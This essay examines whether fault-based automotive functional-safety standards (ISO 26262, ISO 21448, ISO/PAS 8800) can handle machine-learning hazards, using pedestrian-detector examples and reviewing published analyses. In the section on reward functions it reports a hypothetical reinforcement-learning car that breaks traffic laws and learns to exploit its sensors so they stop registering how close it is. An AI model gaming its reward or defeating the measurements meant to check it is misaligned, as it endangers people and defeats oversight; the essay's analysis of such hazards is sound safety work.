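# Can functional-safety standards built around faults handle the hazards of machine learning?

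## What do functional-safety standards mean by a fault?

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic equipment. Its methods developed over several decades in aerospace, process plants and other industries, and carmakers now use them to develop airbags, stability control and brakes that a computer can apply. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the field's general standard, IEC 61508. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the version for road vehicles, ISO 26262, whose first edition came out in 2011 and current edition in 2018.

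Functional-safety standards were developed for control systems whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Cars now also have machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from a trained model. An ML component can miss a pedestrian even when no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. Whether standards built around faults can handle such failures depends a good deal on what counts as a fault.

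In an automatic emergency braking system, a camera films the road ahead, and a computer decides whether a pedestrian is in the car's path and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), calls a whole system like this an "item" and any piece of it, hardware or software, an "element".

### From fault to hazard

ISO defines five terms that build on one another. The right-hand column applies them to a brake computer with a defective memory chip.

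| Term | Meaning in ISO 26262 (2018) | In the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail" | One bit of the memory that stores distances is stuck at 1 |
| Error | A discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the true, specified or correct one | The computer stores 40 metres for a pedestrian who is 8 metres away |
| Failure | The end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect | The computer sends no brake command |
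| Malfunctioning behaviour | "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent" | The car does not brake for the pedestrian |
| Hazard | "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item" | Loss of emergency braking |

In binary, 8 is 001000 and 40 is 101000, so if the leftmost bit is stuck at 1, a distance of 8 metres reads as 40. The stuck bit has no effect when the pedestrian is 40 metres away, because that bit should then be 1. A fault can therefore exist in a system for years without producing an error, and an error need not cause a failure if, for example, a plausibility check rejects the reading.

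What counts as a fault also depends on the level at which an engineer looks. In Part 10, the standard's guidelines, ISO treats a component's failure as a fault of the item that contains it, so the memory chip's failure is a fault of the emergency brake as a whole. A failure of the item is a hazard only if it can contribute to an accident in certain circumstances. ISO's example is a car that jerks suddenly as it starts to cross an intersection. Harm means injury or damage to health, so a crushed bumper does not count.

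The definition of "hazard" is narrow. According to a note beneath it, the word generally means any potential source of harm, whatever the cause. The vocabulary also defines a "non-functional hazard" as one that arises from something other than malfunctioning behaviour, which, taken literally, contradicts the definition of "hazard". The drafters evidently knew about such dangers and chose to leave them out of scope.

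### Design intent

ISO defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so its scope depends mostly on what "malfunctioning behaviour" means. The term covers both failures and unintended behaviour. A failure is by definition caused by a fault, but the definition as worded requires only that unintended behaviour depart from the item's design intent.

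So what is the design intent? The vocabulary has 185 entries and none of them covers it. The nearest is "intended functionality", the behaviour that someone has specified for the item at the level of the whole vehicle. For a hand-written controller the gap between what the designers wanted and what they specified is often small. For a pedestrian detector it can be wide. If the intent is that the car brakes for every pedestrian, each miss is malfunctioning behaviour. If the intent is that the detector finds 99 pedestrians in 100 under stated conditions, a detector that misses the hundredth is working as designed, and the danger is no hazard in ISO's sense. (A companion standard, ISO 21448, has the term "functional insufficiency" for performance that is inadequate although nothing is broken.)

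Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, reads the definition narrowly, so that functional safety covers departures from the intended behaviour but not whether that behaviour is itself safe. The scope clause of Part 10 supports this reading, since it excludes the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems.

The definitions also differ between editions. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of the firm's safety-analysis software, has an older wording, apparently that of 2011. In that wording, an error can arise from "unforeseen operating conditions" as well as from a fault, and a note adds that a failure can result from an incorrect specification. Both remarks make it easier to fit ML into the standard, but both are missing from the corresponding 2018 entries. The 2018 note on errors mentions only faults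 as a source, though it does not rule out others. The wording may change again, as a new vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), was a working draft in March 2026.

### A wider meaning of "fault"

Computer scientists who study dependability use the same words more broadly. The standard reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Service is correct when it carries out the system's function, so a system that meets its specification can still fail if the specification described the function badly.

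Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arose during development or use, inside or outside the system, in hardware or software, and from natural causes or human action. Each viewpoint has two options, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Many of the rest make no sense because, for example, a natural event such as a lightning strike has no intent. In this scheme, an operator's mistake can be a fault, and so can an outside disturbance that exploits a weakness in the system.

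Suppose the pedestrian detector misses a wheelchair user because its training images contained none. Under the broad usage, the gap in the images is a fault once an investigator judges that it caused the miss. Under ISO's usage, someone has to show that the gap was an abnormal condition, which requires a norm for what a training set should contain. The broad usage is more convenient here, but if a fault is whatever caused the error, then "every error traces back to a fault" is true by definition and doesn't help an engineer find the fault before the accident.

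Everyday usage is looser than the standards' definitions. FAME's *Failure* (2025), part of an EU-funded taxonomy for automated transport, adapts ISO's definition of a failure, then explains a failure as "any fault in the system" that keeps a vehicle from finishing its journey. This merges two terms that ISO keeps separate.

### Systematic and random faults

ISO 26262 separates random hardware faults from systematic faults. A random hardware fault, such as a stuck memory bit, appears at an unpredictable time, but across many chips such failures follow a probability distribution. Engineers can therefore give the chip a failure rate, usually in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation).

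A systematic fault lies in the design or in the process that produced it, and it causes failures deterministically. Suppose a programmer passes the distance to a pedestrian in feet to a routine that expects metres. The routine then treats a pedestrian 8 metres away as about 26 metres away, and the car brakes too late. Every car with that software has the same fault and will fail in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers can remove the fault only by changing the design or the process, not by replacing parts.

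Part 10 counts all software faults as systematic, because code does not wear out. Schildbach traces them to bad requirements and coding bugs, and adds that nobody can test software as exhaustively as hardware. Engineers therefore rely mostly on the development process, which is why the software rules in ISO 26262 mostly concern how people specify, write, review and test the code.

### From IEC 61508 to an ASIL

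IEC 61508 is a generic standard on which each industry can base its own. Its model is a piece of equipment, such as an industrial plant, with a control system and safety functions that reduce the risk, often in a separate protection system. According to Part 10 of ISO 26262, this model fits cars badly because a car's safety depends on how its ordinary control systems behave, and engineers cannot always single out a separate safety function. IEC 61508 is also designed around systems that a firm builds once or in small numbers and validates after installation, whereas a carmaker has to validate the design before series production starts.

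Both standards grade the rigour they require. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, which it states as probabilities. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. An ASIL mainly sets how much care developers must take against systematic faults, but it also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures.

Development follows a V-model, which engineers draw as a letter V. They work down the left side, defining the item, analysing its hazards, setting safety goals and refining those goals into requirements for hardware and software. They build the hardware and write the code at the bottom, then work up the right side, integrating and testing. Each stage of testing checks the product against the requirements at the same height on the left. ISO defines verification as determining whether an object meets its specified requirements,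 so the requirements must be specified before verification can begin.

The grade comes from the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), near the top of the left side. Schildbach sets out the steps as the 2011 edition had them. Engineers list the item's possible malfunctions and combine each with driving situations to get "hazardous events". They then rate every event on three scales:

- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
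- Exposure, from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (it occurs very often).
- Controllability, from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they can hardly avoid it or cannot avoid it at all).

If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the level. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum, or a zero for any rating, calls only for ordinary quality management.

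Two hazardous events for the emergency brake, with invented but plausible ratings, show how exposure affects the ASIL. In the first, a pedestrian steps out and the system does not brake. The result can be fatal (S3), the situation is fairly rare (E2), and an attentive driver can often brake in time (C2). The sum is 7, which gives ASIL A. In the second, the system brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway. This can also be fatal (S3), the situation is very common (E4), and the driver behind can sometimes still stop (C2). The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. On these ratings, the phantom braking requires more rigour than the missed pedestrian only because cars are on busy motorways far more often than they meet a pedestrian who steps out. Both levels also depend on someone watching the road, because controllability assumes an average driver in a fit state. Changing the missed pedestrian's rating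 from C2 to C3 raises the level from A to B. Schildbach expects C3 to be the general case once a car drives itself and the occupants may be unable to intervene.

Each event with an ASIL needs at least one safety goal. In Part 10's airbag example, the hazard is unintended deployment, and the goal is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it. A functional concept can then add a redundant check that the car is in a collision, and a technical concept can implement the check with two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits that must both close.

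Engineers commonly use two methods to find out how a system could violate a safety goal. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects upwards through the system. For example, if the camera cable comes loose, the computer receives no image and the car does not brake. In fault tree analysis, the analyst puts the violation of a safety goal at the top ("the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path") and works down to its possible causes, joining them with OR where any one is enough and with AND where several must occur together. The smallest combinations of causes that lead to the top event are called its minimal cut sets. Both methods start from the idea that something fails, unlike system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which analysts use to look for unsafe control actions whether or not a part has failed.

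### How a trained model comes about

Nobody can write down rules that pick out every pedestrian from the pixels of a camera image. Developers therefore collect a training set, a large number of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and choose a model, usually a neural network, with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Write $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its correct label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the model's answer with parameters $\theta$. Training searches for parameters that make the average penalty for wrong answers small:

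$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images and $\ell$ is the penalty for a single answer. Even if the code that runs this search has no bugs, the resulting detector will still get some images wrong.

Developers estimate how many mistakes a model makes by running it on labelled images kept out of training. If it gets 200 of 20,000 wrong, its residual error rate is 1 per cent. That figure is an average over images like those in the test. It does not predict which pedestrian the detector will miss, and it may be far too low for a kind of street or weather that the test images hardly cover. Developers can make the car brake on weaker evidence of a pedestrian so that it misses fewer people, but it will then brake for more shadows. Schildbach lists ML among the techniques for which engineers find it hard to verify safety goals set in advance.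 Pedestrian detection shows why, since no line of code corresponds to the requirement "detect pedestrians".

Reinforcement learning suits components that choose actions, such as one that decides when and how hard to brake. The model tries actions, normally in a simulator, and a reward function scores the results. For example, the function might subtract 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each hard stop. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average total score over many simulated trips. The designers write the reward function but not the behaviour that results from training. Apart from the choice of simulated situations, the reward function is the main way they specify what they want the model to do.

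## How does the argument run that machine-learning hazards fit the existing rules?

The claim that hazards from machine learning (ML) fit the existing rules comes from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017). The three University of Waterloo researchers reviewed the ten parts of the standard's 2011 edition for places where an ML component needs different treatment from ordinary software. They found five, all in the parts on hazard analysis and software development, and recommended changes for each. Their claim about the existing rules takes up one paragraph and covers only some of the hazards they discuss.

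### Reward functions as faults

Salay and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of a car that has learned to drive by reinforcement learning. In one, the car breaks traffic laws to reach its destination sooner. In the other, the reward function takes points off for driving too close to other cars, and the car learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. This works because the function can only penalise a short measured distance, and the measurement comes from the sensors. Their argument about such cases runs as follows:

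1. A fault in the reward function can make a component fail in surprising ways.
2. Engineers can trace the resulting hazards to that fault.
3. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour.
4. So these hazards fit the existing guidelines of ISO 26262, even if only ML components produce them.

Salay and colleagues state 1, 2 and 4. They leave 3 implicit, though they quote ISO's definition of a hazard a paragraph earlier. The argument also needs a step between 2 and 3, because a hazard that engineers can trace to a fault does not necessarily arise from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO's definition of a failure, as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault, provides that step. The designers intended the car to keep its distance, and it stops doing so because the reward function is faulty. The car has therefore failed, and any failure counts as malfunctioning behaviour.

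This argument depends on calling the reward function faulty. Its code may be exactly what the designers meant to write, and then the mistake is in what they asked for. If a reward function is a kind of specification, the note on incorrect specifications in ISO's older vocabulary covers that mistake. The 2018 edition dropped the note, so the step from reward function to failure is probably harder to defend now than when the paper came out.

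### Failure modes

Salay and colleagues next ask whether ML brings new kinds of fault and failure. They think it does bring new kinds of fault, though fewer than it seems. A neuron that randomly changes its connections in a running network is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network, though it looks peculiar to neural networks. Faults in the network's topology (the layout of its neurons and connections), in the learning algorithm or in the training set are new, because hand-written software has none of these.

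They find no new failures, and their reasoning is short:

1. Whatever the fault in an ML component, all it can do is raise the component's error rate, so that the component gives an incorrect output for some input.
2. Most software failures also take the form of an incorrect output for some input.
3. So the failure analysis of an ML component is no different from that of a programmed one, and the existing recommendations of ISO 26262 apply.

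This argument is convincing for the part of an FMEA that traces effects upwards. An engineer analysing the emergency brake asks what happens if the detector misses a pedestrian or reports one who isn't there. The car fails to brake in the first case and brakes unnecessarily in the second, whether the detector is a neural network or hand-written C code.

A case study from the Swedish research institute RISE gives this argument some support. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) examine a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. A badly wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, uncontrolled overheating. The researchers treat the model as a sensor and take its failure modes from the list for sensors in ISO 26262: a value out of range, a constant offset, a value that sticks and a value that oscillates.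 They add no failure mode specific to AI, but they do add two concerns about causes: whether the training data are good enough and whether the data stay valid as conditions change.

The reasoning is weaker on how likely a failure is and what causes it, because an error rate is an average. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 200 of 20,000 test images. If the misses are scattered, the next frame will often correct the error. If all 200 images show wheelchair users, the error rate and failure mode are the same, but the car may never brake for a wheelchair user.

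The first premise also suits a detector better than a component that chooses actions, because people can label an image and compare the detector's output with the label. When a car has learned to hide from its own sensors, each steering command may look reasonable on its own, and it is not obvious which one was incorrect.

Salay and colleagues do recommend that ISO require fault-detection tools made for ML, such as a technique that other researchers developed for tracing misclassifications to bad training data.

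### The hazard they leave out

Salay and colleagues think one kind of hazard does not fit the existing rules. A driver who thinks the car is smarter than it is may stop monitoring an automated steering function. They consider classing this as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 26262 already requires carmakers to mitigate, but think this may be too simple. As driver assistance becomes more sophisticated, the driver's role in correcting its malfunctions becomes more critical, while the automation can erode the driver's skill and ability to respond. That loss of skill raises the risk even though the driver has not misused anything and nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

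They ask ISO to widen its definition of a hazard to include harm that can come from complex interactions between people and the vehicle without any malfunction. They point out that ISO's own note to the definition already gives this wider sense. To identify such hazards, they suggest drawing on research into how drivers adapt to assistance systems and how people interact with robots.

The sentence about reward functions comes from the same discussion of whether ISO should change its definition of a hazard. In that context, "fit within the existing guidelines" probably means only that the definition can stay as it is for hazards like these. It can hardly mean that a carmaker need only follow the guidelines, because the rest of the paper lists ways in which they do not suit ML.

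### Three tests of fit

People who say that a hazard fits a standard could mean any of three things, and it is worth giving each its own test.

- *Naming test*: someone can name the cause of the hazard as a fault.
- *Scope test*: the hazard arises from malfunctioning behaviour, so ISO 26262 covers it.
- *Methods test*: the methods that ISO 26262 prescribes find the hazard and reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

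A programmer's confusion of feet with metres passes all three tests. It is a systematic fault, it makes the car brake too late, and a reviewer or a single test with a known distance will catch it. The complacent driver fails the scope test, but an investigator could still call the driver's lapse a fault, because Avižienis and colleagues use the term broadly enough to cover an operator's mistake. A hazard can therefore pass the naming test and remain outside the standard.

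If everyone agrees that the reward function was faulty, the car that hides from its sensors passes the naming test and, under ISO's definition of a failure, the scope test. The methods test is harder to pass. A reviewer who reads the reward function will find a penalty for driving too close, which is what the requirement asked for. A tester who measures distance with the car's own sensors will find no short distances. Salay and colleagues have shown that there is a fault to find, but this doesn't give engineers a way to find it before release. Their evidence on methods is in a separate part of the paper, where they go through the techniques that ISO prescribes for software.

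### How many of the prescribed techniques apply

Salay and colleagues count 75 software development techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262. For each ASIL, ISO highly recommends a technique, recommends it or makes no recommendation. Thirty-four of the techniques apply to a single software unit, and the rest apply to the architecture that joins the units. Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 into three classes.

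| Class | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | Analysis of boundary values, which means testing at the edges of the input range | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
| Directly applicable | Fault injection | Engineers can break links in a neural network or change its weights at random |
| Adapt | Walk-through, in which people go through the implementation step by step | Nobody can read a network's weights as a reviewer reads code |
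| Not applicable | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to this rule |

About 40 per cent of the 34 techniques (13 or 14) do not apply at all. ISO highly recommends many of those that apply directly, but mostly for the lower ASILs, so they help least with the highest risks.

The finding that 60 per cent of the techniques still apply holds only if engineers use ML for single units and connect those units with ordinary code. It does not cover end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Salay and colleagues advise against such systems. The network has no separate units to review, and any internal structure an engineer identifies may change arbitrarily at the next training run.

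The percentage is also a poor guide to safety, because it counts techniques and not the hazards they prevent. A year later, two of the three authors, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), sorted the techniques by type in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They judge ten of the 34 unit-level techniques inapplicable to ML because these are design principles such as limiting the use of pointers and avoiding unconditional jumps. These ten probably account for most of the 40 per cent that do not apply. A team loses little by skipping a rule about pointers in a model that has none, but it loses more if nobody can do a walk-through.

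A technique that applies is also of little use if it finds nothing. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*. They give the share of highly recommended techniques that engineers can use or adapt as 70 per cent, whereas the 2017 text implies about 60, but they point out that the analysis does not cover how effective those techniques are against the new failure modes and hazards. The analysis therefore leaves the methods test undecided.

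Salay and colleagues propose that ISO specify the techniques it requires by their intent and maturity rather than by their details. The rule on variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide bugs, so ISO could ask for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let each field decide which ones qualify. This would also remove the bias towards languages like C. But someone has to accept the techniques first, and Salay and Czarnecki concede that most good practice in ML still lacks consensus.

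### What two safety experts advised

In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) narrowed the list to the 27 unit-level techniques that ISO highly recommends for ASIL D. They sent these, with the Waterloo group's comments, to two experts on automotive functional safety. After receiving written answers, they interviewed each expert, one for 48 minutes and the other for 30.

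According to the Waterloo assessment, seven of the 27 techniques need adapting: semi-formal notations, inspection, semi-formal verification, static code analysis, back-to-back tests of a model against the code, and two measures of how much of the code the tests exercise, branch coverage and MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage). Some of the other 20 do not apply, such as the rule that programmers initialise their variables. Henriksson and colleagues argue that the purpose of most such rules, to make a unit easier to understand, carries over to ML. This is close to the proposal to go by intent.

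The experts agreed on three suggestions:

- ISO should place requirements on the training process and the design of the network, because nobody is going to understand the finished network connection by connection.
- Testers should measure how sensitive a model is to small disturbances in its input.
- Test cases need more careful design, including ways to detect when a model is uncertain or outside the conditions it was trained for.

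Branch coverage shows why the experts preferred sensitivity. A branch is a point where code can take one of two paths, and testers of ordinary software want to try both. A typical neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a few images can exercise all its branches whether or not it can recognise a pedestrian. Henriksson and colleagues list branch coverage as something current tools can handle, but also call it irrelevant for a neural network. A team could therefore complete this step of the standard without learning anything about the detector. Two interviews are limited evidence, and Henriksson and colleagues present them as first steps.

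### Rewriting the software rules

Salay and Czarnecki made the most thorough attempt to fit ML into the existing rules. They went through the requirements of Part 6 one by one and, where a requirement did not suit ML, adapted it or proposed a new one. They focused mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so they largely leave out the reward functions of the 2017 argument.

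They start from the principle behind the software rules, which is that enough rigour in development brings the risk from software failures down to an acceptable level. Two obstacles stand in the way. The developers have no complete specification, since it may be impossible to write one for "pedestrian", and they cannot interpret the finished model. To measure what each obstacle costs, Salay and Czarnecki calculate a score for each ASIL:

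$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the methods that remain usable}}{\text{total weight of all the methods}}$$

A method that ISO highly recommends for that ASIL has a weight of 2, and one that it merely recommends has a weight of 1. A score of 1 means that nothing is lost. These are the averages over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
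| A specification, but no interpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, and the paper gives no score for that combination. If the second problem can only remove more methods, the scores are at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

The main proposal is to replace the complete specification with two partial ones, one for the detector's behaviour and one for its data. In the first, developers write down the properties they can state, for example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or that moving the whole image one pixel to the right must not change the answer. In symbols, if $F$ is the detector and $g$ is the shift, then $F(g(I)) = F(I)$ for every image $I$. In the second, they specify the data, including which situations the images must cover, with more examples where the risk is higher. Reviewers can then check the data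 against that specification before anyone trains a model.

Another new requirement is that, before using ML, a team must show that ordinary code would not do. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" meets this requirement, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does not, because a programmer can specify an obstacle and detect it with radar or lidar. After training, the team must also analyse the training procedure for faults, such as a camera mounted at a different angle in the training car or a loss function (the penalty for wrong answers) that represents safety inadequately. The loss function is the closest counterpart in supervised learning to a reward function, so this analysis requires someone to look for the fault that Salay and colleagues had only named, though what the analyst should look for remains mostly open.

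ISO's existing rules require unit tests to demonstrate that software meets its specification. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that, at every ASIL, each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. A very low failure rate is acceptable for hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures, but programmers can eliminate every software error on a known input. A detector with 200 mistakes in 20,000 images would therefore require 200 assessments, and retraining it to remove them may produce a different model with different mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 argument, because even if an ML fault can only raise the error rate, the software rules allow no known errors.

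### Starting from the whole vehicle

Radlak and colleagues, most of them at the safety consultancy exida, object that starting ML work at the software stage is too late, because other engineers may already have chosen sensors that cannot do the job or a computer too small for two independent networks. They keep the structure of ISO 26262 and assign ML tasks to its "work products", the documents that a team must produce at each stage. They argue that carmakers and suppliers already know this structure and that the standard leaves enough room for interpretation to fit ML methods into it.

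They illustrate the scheme with an invented lane-keeping system that drives by itself on dry motorways in daylight at up to 120 km/h. The hazard analysis includes incorrect lane detection caused by the model's limitations, and the safety goal is to keep the car in its lane. The requirements call for images taken in different weather conditions, with two people independently marking the lanes in each. Later documents record that the second set of markings is a copy of the first, shifted by a constant distance, and that two networks meant to check each other have similar designs and the same training data. A final check finds no winter images of motorways.

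A gap in the training data, such as missing winter images, is a fault in ISO's sense only if it violates some norm. The scheme can help with the naming test by supplying that norm as a written data requirement. Reviewers can then find the gap by comparing two documents. But if nobody thought to require images of winter roads, or of wheelchair users for a pedestrian detector, the comparison won't reveal that they are missing.

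The hazard in the example may also fail the scope test, because a model with limitations may have no fault in ISO's sense. Radlak and colleagues address this by borrowing from the early version of ISO 21448, the companion standard on functional insufficiencies, so their argument depends on two standards rather than one. They call the scheme a preliminary proposal. They had not validated it, which would require writing the requirements, collecting data to match, training the model and testing the car on the road.

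ISO has since divided the problem in a similar way. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification ISO already plans to revise, applies a tailored version of ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and an extension of ISO 21448 to functional insufficiencies. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient by itself for some AI technology, but for ML the specification has an annex on the gaps. The older standards still cover hazard analysis, and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 keeps the narrow definition of a hazard that Salay and colleagues wanted to broaden.

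## Is a wrong output from a correctly built model a fault?

ISO treats malfunctions and functional insufficiencies separately in its 2024 specification on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, so engineers have to decide which of the two a given mistake is. This is easy when a memory chip breaks, but harder when a correctly built pedestrian detector misses someone.

### One missed pedestrian, four causes

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses an unlit road at night, the detector in the emergency brake reports nobody, and the car does not brake. Any of the following could be the cause:

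- *Bit flip*: radiation inverts one bit in the memory that holds the model's parameters, and the changed parameter lowers the detector's score for this pedestrian.
- *Labelling bug*: people marked the pedestrians correctly, but the script that turns their marks into training labels lost the marks on every image taken after dark. Training therefore penalised the model for reporting pedestrians at night.
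- *Data gap*: the training images show no pedestrians at night, because the camera cars only went out by day.
- *Residual error*: the images include thousands of pedestrians at night and the code has no bugs. The detector finds 99 per cent of the pedestrians in the night-time test images but misses this one.

Under ISO 26262, the bit flip is a random hardware fault. The memory in this one car no longer holds the correct data, and an engineer can show this by comparing it with a good copy.

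The labelling bug is a systematic fault, a programmer's mistake like confusing feet with metres. But the script never runs in a car. ISO covers such programs in the part of the standard on supporting processes. The draft of that part's next edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, lists the topic as "confidence in the use of software tools".

A detector may be bad at finding pedestrians at night because a script lost their labels or because nobody collected the night-time images. In both cases the parameters are exactly the ones that training produced, so an engineer who has only the finished model may be unable to tell which happened. Whether the model has a fault therefore depends on how it was developed.

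### Functional insufficiencies

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that can behave dangerously without having any of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. For example, a function may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly, a system may cope badly with variations in its sensor input, or a decision-making algorithm may do something people do not expect. ISO says these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

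A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. The specification is insufficient if engineers asked for the wrong thing or left something out. For example, a car might be unable to handle uncommon road signs because nobody listed them. Performance is insufficient if the technology cannot do what the task requires, as when a camera picks up too little light at night.

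An insufficiency does harm only in certain circumstances. ISO calls a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. For the missed pedestrian, the insufficiency is the detector's weakness at night, and the triggering condition is a dark coat on an unlit road. (Foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, can also be a triggering condition.)

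The change from ISO 26262 is clearest in the definition of a hazard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft issued for comment before the final standard, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the system". ISO 26262 uses "malfunctioning" instead of "hazardous". The new wording covers a car that does exactly what its designers specified and still endangers someone.

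ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by asking whether a scenario is hazardous and whether the developers know about it:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. The scenario of pedestrians in dark coats is in Area 3 until someone thinks of it. It moves to Area 2 if a test driver notices that the car failed to detect one. The developers can then add an infrared camera, switch the function off in the dark or have the car hand control back to the driver. If tests show that the change works, the scenario moves to Area 1.

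Developers can test known scenarios one by one. For unknown ones they depend on long test drives, simulation and, after sale, reports from cars on the road. They also need a criterion for when to stop testing. The 2021 draft gives the example of a tolerable accident rate per kilometre, which developers derive from traffic statistics.

The standard has a narrower scope than its title suggests. It applies where safety depends on situational awareness that comes from complex sensors and algorithms, as in emergency braking or automated driving. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and established functions such as airbags and stability control. It also excludes "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series".

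### Where the line is disputed

With both standards in view, the four causes divide as follows.

| Cause | Under ISO 26262 | Under ISO 21448 | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | Random hardware fault | Excluded | None |
| Labelling bug | Systematic fault | Excluded, if ISO 26262 covers it | Whether a fault in a development tool makes the model itself faulty |
| Data gap | Systematic fault if the data break a written requirement, otherwise doubtful | Insufficient specification if nobody asked for night images, and insufficient performance of the detector | Whether a gap that no rule forbids is abnormal |
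| Residual error | No fault on the narrow reading | Insufficient performance | Whether the miss departs from the design intent |

ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. But ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, which covers systematic faults, so on that reading it would exclude its own subject. ISO resolves this by pointing to the remedies. The measures against insufficiencies are specific to ISO 21448, while ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. The boundary between the standards therefore depends on what engineers do about a problem at least as much as on what kind of problem it is.

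The argument for calling the data gap a fault is that it fits the definition of a systematic fault. The gap is in the design, it causes a miss whenever the same conditions recur, and replacing parts will not remove it. If a programmer had written a rule to ignore every figure darker than a certain shade of grey, everyone would call the rule a fault. A model that has learned the same rule from daylight images will miss the same pedestrians.

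Another argument is based on the output. If the design intent is that the car brakes for every pedestrian, failing to brake for one is malfunctioning behaviour whatever the cause, even if the cause is the model's residual error.

The argument against calling such an output a fault rests on the word "abnormal" in ISO's definition. It is hard to identify an abnormal condition behind the detector's residual error. Training went as planned, every car has the same parameters, and all detectors of this kind make some mistakes. The developers knew this, measured the miss rate before release and accepted it.

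The last of these points is weaker than it looks. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, so a carmaker also accepts in advance that a few chips will fail, and a chip that fails is still faulty. However, a failed chip differs from a sound one, while the detector that misses the pedestrian in the dark coat is bit-for-bit identical to the one that found the previous 99.

The argument from design intent is also too broad. It would make every wrong output a malfunction, even a missed detection in fog too thick for any camera to see through. ISO 26262 would then cover nominal performance, which its scope clause excludes. ISO's overview of which standard covers what also counts against the argument. It had no entry for AI in the 2021 draft, but the published version lists functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms separately and assigns them to ISO 21448.

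As the two standards are worded, a residual error is not a fault. The data gap may or may not be one, depending on the written requirements. There is also a practical reason to keep residual errors separate from faults. If they were faults, the software rules, as Salay and Czarnecki read them, would require a separate assessment of each one on the test set. Under ISO 21448, developers can instead argue that the risk from the remaining errors is low enough.

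ISO 21448 is also hard to apply to residual errors, because it relies on identifying triggering conditions. Darkness is a condition that engineers can name, test and avoid. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred and the misses have nothing visible in common, the only triggering condition anyone can name for each miss may be the image itself.

### When nobody can specify a pedestrian

Everything so far assumes that people can say when an output is wrong. In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out that "pedestrian" may have no complete specification. It is hard to decide, for example, whether to count a child on a scooter, a man pushing a bicycle, a road worker lying under a van, someone in a bear costume, or a life-size poster at a bus stop. If no specification settles these cases, the detector's output can't be judged right or wrong, and no fault can be identified to start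 the chain from fault to error to failure.

The lack of a specification is a problem mainly in borderline cases, where it is unclear whether something counts as a pedestrian. ISO's definition of an error allows an output to be compared with a true or correct value as well as a specified one, so an output can be an error even without a specification. The person in the dark coat is a pedestrian on any definition, and no investigator would need a specification to conclude that the detector was wrong.

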